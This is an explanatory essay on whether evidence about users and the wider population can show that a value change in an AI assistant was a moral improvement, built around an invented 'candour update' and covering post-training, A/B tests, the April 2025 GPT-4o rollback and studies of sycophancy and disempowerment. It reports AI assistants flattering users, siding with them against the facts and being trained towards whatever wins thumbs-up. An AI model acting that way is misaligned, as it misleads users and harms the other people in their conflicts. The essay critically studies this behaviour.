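# Population-level evidence that a change in a deployed AI's values was a moral improvement

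## The question and an example to test it on

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People consult assistants about code and spreadsheets, and also about quarrels, debts and whether to leave a job. Answers to personal questions express values, in that they treat some things as more right, important or appropriate than others. Developers sometimes alter these values on purpose, usually hoping to improve them. Such an alteration is a value change. It is hard to say whether evidence about people, meaning the assistant's users and those around them, could confirm that a value change was an improvement. Most of what developers measure concerns the assistant's answers or how well users liked them.

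### How values get in, and how a change gets out

Developers build an assistant from a model that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. At that stage the model's answers have no consistent character. They give it one through further training, called post-training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic write down the character they want.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a fairly small set of hard rules, which users cannot override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else. One default is to avoid sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and writes it primarily for the model, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for human readers.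 Anthropic gives reasons along with instructions because it expects a model that knows the reasons to handle new situations better.

These documents take effect through training. In OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to the last of these. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behaviour, so a developer can change an assistant's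 values without editing the written document. At Anthropic, Claude does part of the training work. It writes practice conversations and ranks possible responses against the constitution, and later versions train on the results.

Developers can also change a deployed AI more quickly by editing its system prompt, which requires no retraining. The system prompt is a block of instructions placed ahead of every conversation. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users, the company edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and then took about a day to restore the old model.

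Before releasing a new version, OpenAI tests it on sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, checks it for safety and then tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test. In an A/B test, users are randomly assigned to the existing version (A) or the new one (B) over the same period. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them most likely comes from the version. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results look good, the company releases the new version to everyone, sometimes within two days.

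Users rarely choose these changes. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a revised one that is meant, among other things, to offer a correction when simply agreeing would not help (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). Only a small fraction of them pay, so a single change to the free default reaches most users.

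### The candour update

Suppose a company runs an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, and the assistant takes the user's side in personal conflicts. A man writes that his sister has stopped speaking to him since he told their parents about her debts. The assistant replies that he acted out of concern and that she is overreacting. The company then ships an update, and the new version asks the man whether his sister told him about the debts in confidence. He says she did, and the assistant replies that he broke a confidence and that her anger is understandable.

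This is the candour update. The update, the brother and the sister are all invented. The sister is the counterpart, meaning the other person in a conflict that a user discusses with the assistant. If the brother apologises to her, makes amends or behaves differently afterwards, that is repair. The update is not a tendency to blame users. If the sister had run up the debts in her brother's name, the new version would still ask about her side, but it should then conclude that he has nothing to apologise for.

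The example resembles a real case. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic reports finding roughly 38,000 requests for personal guidance in a sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. A common form was agreeing that the other party was in the wrong based only on the user's account. Anthropic then used artificial conversations based on the situations that produced the problem to train its next models. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor in relationship guidance. That comparison comes from a deliberately hard test, in which the new model had to continue real conversations that an older model had already handled sycophantically. It doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25% to about 12%.

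### Three claims in one sentence

"The update was an improvement" may mean that the assistant's answers are better by some standard. Anthropic's halved rate is a finding of this kind. So is OpenAI's measurement of how consistently its models follow the Model Spec, which gave 72% for GPT‑4o and 87% for the later GPT‑5.4 Thinking. For the candour update, a researcher would collect stories of conflicts and give them to both versions. The answers are better if the new version more often tells users at fault that they are at fault, and does not start blaming users who were wronged. This can be established without contacting any users. But someone has to write the standard, and in OpenAI's case it was the company that trains the models.

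The same sentence may mean that users judge or act better. For example, the brother might come to see that he broke a confidence, or he might call his sister and say so. He might do one without the other, since many people concede a point in private but never admit it to the person they wronged. Better answers don't guarantee either. He may close the app in irritation, take the story to a rival assistant, or leave out the awkward detail next time.

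Or it may mean that moral life in the population has improved, so that people in conflict across a whole country, for example, treat each other more fairly and repair more of the damage they do. This includes the sister, who may never have opened the app, and people whose quarrels nobody has discussed with an assistant. The claim could be false even if users did act better. For instance, apologies might lose some of their worth once everybody suspects that a machine prompted them. That is speculation, but no study confined to users could rule it out.

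The claim about answers needs evidence only about the model, while the claims about users and the population need much more evidence, and it has to be about people. These claims are easy to confuse because a company can state all of them in the same words.

The outcome is what we want to know about. For the candour update, it might be whether people who have wronged someone put it right, which mostly happens where the company can't see it. A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome, such as the thumbs-up rate or the share of conversations in which the user says he will apologise. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it changes with the outcome, and someone has to check that it does. OpenAI describes its sets of test questions as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users, but even a perfect measure of usefulness to the brother wouldn't show what happened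 to his sister.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40 of every 100 users who were at fault in a conflict apologise within a month of consulting the new version. If 30 of the same 100 would have apologised after consulting the old version, the update produced ten more apologies, but if 45 would have, it produced five fewer. The figure of 40 alone therefore doesn't show whether the update helped. Nobody can observe the same person under both versions at once, so the counterfactual has to be estimated from other people or other times.

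Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its study cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead, and it proposes follow-up interviews. Interviews would help establish the outcome, since people can report whether they apologised, but they would help less with the counterfactual, because the brother does not know what he would have done after a different answer.

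### Recording what changed in the model

A researcher has to know what people received before looking for effects on them. The company's description of the update is not enough, because the change it delivered can differ from the one it intended. OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text. It can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text. It cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Anthropic likewise asks readers of its constitution to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality.

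Checking only for the intended change would miss any other changes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for differences that nobody thought to test for. The method compares a model before and after an intervention, as follows.

1. It sorts a large bank of prompts into groups by subject, and both models answer the same prompts at length.
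2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Another language model receives that hypothesis together with fresh answers, without their authorship, and scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A hypothesis survives if the scores separate the two models better than chance would. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
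5. A language model condenses the surviving hypotheses into a few themes for human readers.

Pope and colleagues first tried this on differences they had planted by giving a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run. When they tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, where there was apparently little to find, none of the 135 hypotheses drawn from prompts about personality and values survived.

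Their most relevant result comes from an intervention unrelated to values. They made ten edits to the facts stored in Llama 3 8B, a small open model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional benchmark, which measures only whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" on statements about its character, showed almost no shift. But when the method was applied to the longer answers, an average of 41 of the 135 hypotheses from the personality prompts survived. The edited model drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It also endorsed maximising utility and dominance more often, and more readily justified harm or deception.

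The ethical drift calls for some caution because it appears in the themes, and Pope and colleagues tested the individual hypotheses statistically but not the themes. The differences were also faint. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect discrimination, the surviving hypotheses from the personality prompts averaged about 0.63. Developers also do not normally change an assistant's values by editing facts in a raw model. The result does establish that a narrow intervention can have broad effects that a yes-or-no benchmark misses. That seems reason enough to audit an update that aims at values directly, especially as the method costs only about nine cents per hypothesis.

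For the candour update, the audit would compare the two versions as the public uses them, with the system prompt and features such as memory in place, because these also affect the answers. Some prompts would describe conflicts in which the user is at fault, conflicts in which the user was wronged, and the same quarrel as told by each side. Others would have nothing to do with conflict. Training an assistant to question people's accounts of their quarrels might also make it colder towards the bereaved, or more suspicious of someone describing abuse, and a test of candour wouldn't detect either effect.

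Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts limits what such an audit can find. Their method also judges single replies, whereas the candour update works over several turns. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% where the user did not, which suggests that the later turns matter. People also pushed back more often about relationships than about any other topic. The record therefore has to include conversations in which the brother argues. If the assistant tells him in its first reply that he broke a confidence, but by its third agrees that his sister is being dramatic, the company has delivered much less than it announced.

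The record also determines which later effects anyone can attribute to the change in values. Developers tend to release several changes at once. OpenAI combines many small adjustments into one release, and its August 2026 revision for subscribers also shortened answers and aimed to reduce factual errors, along with making the corrections. Anthropic says that so much changes between generations of Claude that it cannot tell how much of the drop in sycophancy came from the new training data. If repair rose after a release like OpenAI's, the company would have a reason to keep the whole set of changes. To show that candour was responsible, a researcher would need two versions that differ in candour and in as little else as possible, and only the developer can build them.

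## Why approval, use and complaints do not answer it

Within days of shipping the candour update, the company would have thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, return rates and complaints from every country where the assistant runs. These signals cost almost nothing to collect and would show a good deal about how people had taken the update. But when OpenAI based a release decision on signals of this kind in April 2025, it began to reverse the release within days.

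### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had prepared several changes to GPT‑4o, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy too.

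The review before launch did not stop the update. The fixed sets of test questions gave generally good results, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The small group of users who received the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

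OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It later said that the launch was the wrong call and admitted that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to show the problem.

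Users probably did like the new version, as the A/B test indicated, but OpenAI was wrong to treat this as a reason to think the version better. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to help train the new version, and these ratings are among the measures it compares in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn more of them, whatever else has changed, so a good score on that measure was weak evidence.

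The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, and its verdict on the update was about the assistant's answers. The company did not find out whether anyone treated a friend or a sister worse that weekend. Evidence that people can approve of an assistant's answers and still behave worse after reading them has to come from experiments.

### What people preferred, and what they then meant to do

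Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models requests for advice and accounts of things people had done. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The material included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted against the poster in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

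The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They preregistered all three, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Two used written scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas where the Reddit vote had gone against the poster, and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the vote. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to put things right, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight turns with a live model, which was either sycophantic or not.

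The table gives the difference that sycophancy made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Scenarios, with the reply credited to an AI or a human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The same participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic source more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the version caused the differences. A company that saw only the ratings would have picked the version that left people less willing to apologise. It also couldn't count on users to notice the flattery, since participants often described the sycophantic model as objective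 or fair.

Cheng and colleagues also looked at the letters that participants had written to the other person, which are closer to behaviour than stated willingness is. In the non-sycophantic condition, 75% of the letter writers apologised or admitted fault, against 50% in the sycophantic one. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a letter written for an experiment doesn't commit anyone to act. The effect on repair was also smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. In those chats the researchers had only the participant's side of the story, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The scenarios avoid this problem, but they are imaginary. Mikel Galar of the Public University of Navarra, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them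 too readily* (2026), considered the evidence solid but wanted it repeated with more diverse samples.

More seriously, the experiments had no neutral version. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the participant had done, so the difference between the groups could come from flattery in one, criticism in the other, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to present several perspectives and take no side. In a preregistered study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and willingness to repair are different measures, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but together they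 suggest that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the criticism. This matters little for the candour update, because the new version does tell users when they are at fault. It would matter for an update that removed flattery without adding criticism.

The two teams agree on what people prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate three-week trial, users of the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did, but reported lower satisfaction with their dealings with real people (5.51 against 5.70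 on a seven-point scale). That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but the helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed it.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a critical letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish a causal link and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preference. Meng's objections, quoted at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), begin with the human baseline. Highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people respond to each other in life, where friends flatter too. In a published response, Cheng and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the role one expects an AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral source, and their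 findings held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead. They left open how close friends would compare.

This dispute affects the 49% figure but not the experiments, which compared two versions of an AI with each other. Meng's other worry, which bears more directly on approval, is that a less sycophantic assistant might lose some of the empathy and usability that make people adopt it. Cheng and colleagues agreed that emotional validation needs separate study, and pointed out that a warm, friendly manner did not account for the harm in their first experiment. So a developer may be able to keep the warmth and drop the automatic agreement, though users may not like the result as much.

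### Ratings before and after people act

In experiments, researchers ask everyone for a rating, but in ordinary use people volunteer one, usually before they know how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, using both their content and their ratings. It counts people as disempowered when their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being authentically theirs, or their actions no longer fit their values.

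Little of this is directly visible in transcripts, so the study mostly measured the potential for it. The brother who told their parents about his sister's debts can illustrate the categories. There is potential for reality distortion if an assistant confirms, on his word alone, that his sister is turning the family against him. There is potential for value judgment distortion if he asks it whether he is a good person and defers to its answer, and for action distortion if it writes his messages to her and he sends them unchanged.

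The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Anthropic estimates that severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% showed at least moderate potential of some kind.

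For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three categories and across subjects, so it is not only because users rate personal conversations more highly than help with code.

For value judgments and actions, approval fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the potential had become actual, for instance that the user had sent the message and regretted it. For reality distortion, approval stayed above average despite such signs, and most of the users who had apparently acted on a false belief continued to believe it.

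This reversal does not show how often acting on advice turns a satisfied user into a dissatisfied one. Regret was one of the signs used by the classifier, and people who write "I should have listened to my intuition" are unlikely to press thumbs-up in the same conversation. The category leaves out people who acted on the advice and were glad of it, as well as people who regretted it but never came back to say so. The reversal is still a reason to distrust ratings given before the consequences. Later ratings may not always help either, because someone who still holds the false belief will still be grateful for it.

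Sharma and colleagues also caution that people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

They also tested a preference model, which is trained to score answers roughly as people would and which developers use as a reward signal. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers, so at least on these prompts, Anthropic's preference model neither amplified nor corrected the bias in users' ratings.

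Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer" rather than a momentary pleasure that people would disown on reflection. Many people may want someone else to decide, even after thinking it over. The study's definition does not count deference as disempowering in itself, and patients, for example, usually should defer to doctors. If the wish to defer is stable, a developer who overrides it for the users' own good is being paternalistic. Thumbs data cannot distinguish a stable wish from a passing one. Asking the same people again after a few months would be a better test.

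For the candour update, though, even a stable wish would be weaker evidence than it seems. The brother may be entitled to hand his own decisions to an assistant, but his sister has not agreed to this, and his considered approval does not make it acceptable for the assistant to misjudge her.

The same ratings data also show how hard it is to interpret a trend. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which had appeared shortly before June, for several reasons. The rise took months, whereas a new model would have produced a sudden jump. Conversations on high-risk subjects had become more common, although rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or a different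 set of users may have started leaving ratings.

The share of rated conversations that are disempowering could also rise because the model improved elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 (5%) are disempowering and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the coding complaints, the same 50 disempowering conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600. Anthropic reports that sycophancy declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so it is quite possible for the models to become less sycophantic while the ratings data appear to get worse.

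### How approval can rise while repair falls

Even if people who like the advice are more likely to make amends, a rise in approval does not imply that more people will make amends. That correlation is therefore not enough to show that approval ratings are better than nothing, as a small invented example illustrates.

Suppose someone has followed up every user who is at fault in a conflict. Under the old version of the assistant, 60% of these users approve of the advice. Half of those who approve go on to repair the damage, compared with 30% of the others. Under the new version, 80% approve, and 40% of those who approve repair the damage, compared with 20% of the others.

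| | Approve | Repair among approvers | Repair among others | Repair overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| New version | 80% | 40% | 20% | 36% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by the size of each group:

- Old version: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%
- New version: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

Within either version, approvers are 20 percentage points more likely to repair than other users. Yet the overall repair rate fell by six points to 36%, which means 60,000 fewer people repairing in every million such users. The larger share of approvers added four points, but the repair rate dropped by ten points in both groups. An analyst who knew only the old version's figures would have expected 80% approval to raise the overall rate to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%.

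This could happen with a version designed for candour if its questions about the sister are so thoughtful that the brother feels he has dealt with the matter by the end of the chat. He might then give a thumbs-up and never call her. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more strongly that they had talked their situation through enough after talking to a sycophantic AI than after talking to a neutral one. It is unknown whether candid questioning can have this effect, but an approval rate would not rule it out.

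Comparing repair rates among approvers under each version does not work either, because the approvers are not the same people. The old version's overall repair rate was 42%. Suppose that the 40 in every 100 users who did not approve of it were two groups of 20, one repairing at 40% and the other at 20%. If the first group started to approve without changing what they do, repair would fall from 50% to 47.5% among approvers and from 30% to 20% among the others. Both rates would fall even though nobody had behaved differently and the overall rate was still 42%, so only the overall rate shows whether people repaired more.

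Approval would be a safe guide if the new version affected repair only through approval, leaving the repair rates within the two groups unchanged. Anyone who estimates long-term effects from early measures has to make this kind of assumption. But the only way to check it is to measure repair under the new version, and after that, approval is no longer needed to reach a verdict.

The table can also be read from bottom to top, in which case approval falls from 80% to 60% and repair rises from 36% to 42%. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a real candour update is more likely to have this result. A company that judged updates by approval would withdraw it.

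### Return visits and complaints

Use is at least as ambiguous a signal as a button, even though it takes more of people's time, because the number of visits doesn't show why people return or stay away. The brother may open the app every evening while the quarrel with his sister drags on, then have no reason to open it about her again once he apologises and she forgives him. Some of the heaviest use that Sharma and colleagues found came from people who consulted Claude compulsively and felt unable to make everyday decisions without it. But a fall in use might also mean that users resent the new version and have switched to a more flattering rival, in which case the update has helped nobody.

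Users have made opposite complaints within a few months. According to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT users protested in April 2025 that GPT‑4o was so flattering that it was unusable. In August, OpenAI replaced it with GPT‑5, and users protested that the new model did not behave like GPT‑4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), people called GPT‑4o's successors "cold" and "soulless", and no published study had yet tested the claims behind the protest.

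*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that August. They came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Lai warns that the posts may not reflect the views of users who said nothing. The protest was still effective, and OpenAI brought GPT‑4o back as an option within days.

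The posts are also hard to interpret as a judgment on the new model's values. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. Many objected to losing the choice, which would have been a grievance even if GPT‑5 had been better in every respect. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers a much larger set of posts from the same movement, has a separate theme for complaints about notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements. Users who are upset about suddenly losing a familiar assistant may well describe its successor as cold for that reason.

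Suppose the company receives two complaints after the candour update, both reading "It took my sister's side." One is from the brother who broke a confidence. The other is from a man whose sister ran up debts in his name, and the new version wrongly advised him to apologise. The first complaint is a sign that the update is working and the second is a sign that it is failing, but the company can't distinguish them by counting complaints.

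A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. The sister cannot complain about a conversation she has never seen, and people who have been flattered may not mind. Users were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the Reddit discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), and reported that it had damaged their trust in only about 1.3%.

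### What these measures are good for

Approval, use and complaints are still worth collecting. OpenAI's observation that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong is fair, provided someone then finds out what. The company noticed the trouble with GPT‑4o within two days, partly from user feedback, far faster than any study of people's conduct could have found it. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to pause a rollout and read conversations, with the users' permission. In the case of the two brothers, reading the conversations is the only way to tell the complaints apart.

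Approval and use also show whether people will tolerate a change. An update cannot improve how users treat others if it drives those users to a rival, so a company needs to know how many have left and which ones. If most of those who leave are users who treated others badly, the remaining users will look more conscientious than the old user base, and a researcher who does not know about the departures will wrongly credit the update with improving people's behavior.

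Ratings can become more informative if the company asks for them differently. It could ask the brother again a month later, when he knows how his sister reacted, and ask whether he spoke to her as well as whether he liked the advice. His opinion of the advice would still be a rating, but his answer about speaking to her would be a report, however imperfect, of what the company wants to know.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measurement or testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. This helps keep bad changes out, but to identify good ones the company needs a standard that does not depend on how many users were pleased.

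## Writing down what would count as moral improvement

Suppose the company follows up with its users after the candour update and finds that more of those at fault have apologised, and more of those with a real grievance have forgiven the other person. Hardly anyone would object to the apologies. The forgiveness might be mercy, or the assistant might have talked injured people out of a justified complaint, and counting more cases won't show which. If forgiveness had fallen instead, someone at the company could have called that self-respect. Unless the company says in advance whether more forgiveness would be better or worse, it can present either a rise or a fall as a success.

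*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that the claim "there has been moral progress" is too general to be much use, because it doesn't specify whether one society, humanity in general or something else has progressed. It also isn't obvious that every improvement in people's lives is a moral one. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) list the decline of poverty, the end of foot-binding and the spread of voting rights in their survey *Moral progress*, but still ask whether such changes amount to moral progress.

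In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) asks how we can tell, without assuming the answer we already prefer, whether a change in a society's norms for personal relationships is progress. The company has an acute form of this problem because it decided that candour was good, trained the assistant to be candid, and now wants to know whether candour did any good.

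Philosophers have proposed several criteria for moral improvement, mostly with slavery, war and the position of women in mind, so applying them to an AI assistant requires inference.

### Progress as a better way of settling things

The philosopher John Dewey believed that the logic and attitude of successful science could also serve morals and politics, according to *Pragmatism and moral progress* (2013). Philip Kitcher has revived much of this project. He holds that people's capacity to guide themselves by norms originally helped them become more responsive to each other and cooperate (Hopster, *Explaining historical moral convergence*, 2019). On this account, morality exists to solve certain problems, and a change is progress if it helps solve them better.

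Kitcher thinks that past moral progress was mostly blind and lucky, and wants to make it more systematic. His lectures, published as *Moral Progress*, propose a method for identifying morally problematic situations and justifying solutions to them, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. The method relies on collective discussion, according to the publisher's description on the bookseller Akademika's site. This discussion should become more inclusive and better informed, and participants should engage with each other's perspectives and look for actions they can all tolerate.

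The quarrel between the brother and the sister whose debts he revealed is a small problem of this kind. The candour update would be progress if more such quarrels ended in an arrangement acceptable to both people. A researcher would have to ask both of them, and ask again later whether the quarrel had come back. It would count against the update if quarrels ended because one side gave in, or if users learned to talk fluently about the other person's perspective while that person still refused to speak to them. Kitcher admits in *Ethics as a Human Project* that he overemphasised linguistic exchange in an earlier book, *The Ethical Project*, and a study of a chatbot could make the same mistake.

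Problems can go away for bad reasons. A family may rarely quarrel because the sister always yields. Kitcher presumably requires actions to be tolerable by all in order to exclude such cases, but then whether a change counts as moral improvement depends mostly on what people find tolerable. If the sister has learned to tolerate too much, we need some further standard to judge that she has.

Anderson proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms by learning or discovering something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Anderson names two such processes, reducing bias and conducting "experiments in living", which try out principles in practice. The main example is the abolition of slavery. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, had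 to experiment with free labour, and how freed people's disputes over its terms were critical in shaping how others understood freedom. Anderson argues that systematic moral biases are more likely to come to light when everyone affected can help set up and interpret such experiments.

For the candour update, the relevant bias is people's bias towards their own side. Suppose people rate how wrong it is to break a confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. With the old version, they give it 3 when they did it themselves and 6 when someone did it to them. If the new version raises the 3 to a 5, the bias has shrunk from three points to one. If it changes the ratings to 6 for themselves and 3 for others, the bias is just as large but in the opposite direction. That would count against the update, even though users would sound humbler. It would also count against the update if people repeated the assistant's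 verdict without having learned anything about the quarrel, because that would not be a process of discovery.

Anderson's approach also implies that the sister and others in her position should have some say in what the researchers measure and how they interpret the results, because they are among the people affected.

The approach still relies on some moral assumptions, because we need some idea of the right answer to call a departure from it a bias. A mother who judges her son more leniently than a neighbour's son may be biased, or she may owe her son a loyalty that she doesn't owe the neighbour's. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer makes a related complaint about the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who also judges progress by its process. Sauer calls the hesitation behind her view unwarranted. We know that some outcomes are better than others, and it would be odd to leave that knowledge out.

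### Progress as a better place to arrive

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell concentrate on inclusion, moral progress in which people extend moral consideration to those they used to treat as outsiders. Another kind they recognize is better compliance with valid moral norms, as distinct from mere conformity. They treat present beliefs about which norms are valid as provisional.

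Inclusion hardly applies to the brother and sister, who were never outsiders to each other. It matters more when the other person is a neighbour of another religion, an ex-husband's new wife or the person who cleans the office. If the update is progress in this sense, users should become more willing to make amends to such people, and the improvement should be at least as large as for friends and relatives. Suppose that users at fault used to repair 40% of conflicts with relatives and 20% of conflicts with outsiders, and now repair 50% and 20%. Nobody is worse off and the average has risen, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 30, so it would be hard to call this a widening of moral concern. A fall in the figure for outsiders would be plain evidence against the update.

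In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell report that some critics think one needs a moral theory before one can theorise about progress, and that others doubt whether greater inclusion is progress. The candour update shows why doubt about inclusion is reasonable. An assistant that always asks about the other person's side extends consideration to everybody, including a man who beats his wife. If his wife is the user, considering his side may leave her worse off, and we cannot work out how much weight his side deserves from the idea of inclusion alone.

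Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history supports moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks and that we can know some of them. Over the centuries, societies have moved towards what Huemer calls liberalism, which broadly means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3, and slavery, which many societies once accepted, is now illegal in every country. Because attitudes have moved in the same direction on many issues and almost everywhere, Huemer rejects coincidence as an explanation and proposes that liberalism is correct and people have gradually found this out.

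Huemer describes a modest mechanism. At any time, some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries. They persuade others, and the next reformers start from there. For example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Tolerating atheists became easier to accept once religious toleration was normal.

If the candour update brought people closer to the truth about their quarrels, we would expect the two parties, who start from opposite views, to agree more often about who did what wrong and to move towards equal respect. It would count against the update if they disagreed more often, or if they increasingly agreed that whoever has the most power in the family is right.

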